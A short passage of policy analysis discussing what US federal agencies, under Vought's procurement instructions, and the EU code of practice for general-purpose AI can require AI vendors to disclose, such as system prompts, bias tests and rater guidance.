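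An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, safety filters and steps taken during training that affect accuracy. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests that use pairs of political questions. The two questions about Disney adopting and dropping a quota would make such a pair, and the results could reveal a slant even if xAI never disclosed its guidance. The agency can also ask about any training or development outside the United States, which might reveal some rating work done abroad.

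Neither list includes rater guidance, but the second only gives examples, so an agency could request it. A vendor might reply that the guidance is sensitive technical data, which Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding where practicable. His example of such data, however, is a model's parameters, not written rules. Hickok (2026) criticizes Vought's instructions for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

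The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to describe how they intend their models to behave, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026). The description must cover the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt.

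This list also omits rater guidance, but its first item could still cover the purpose of a scoring rule. A company that trains its model to avoid "woke ideology" would have to include that among the model's principles if it described them honestly. The description would not cover a process rule, such as Google's ban on skipping.
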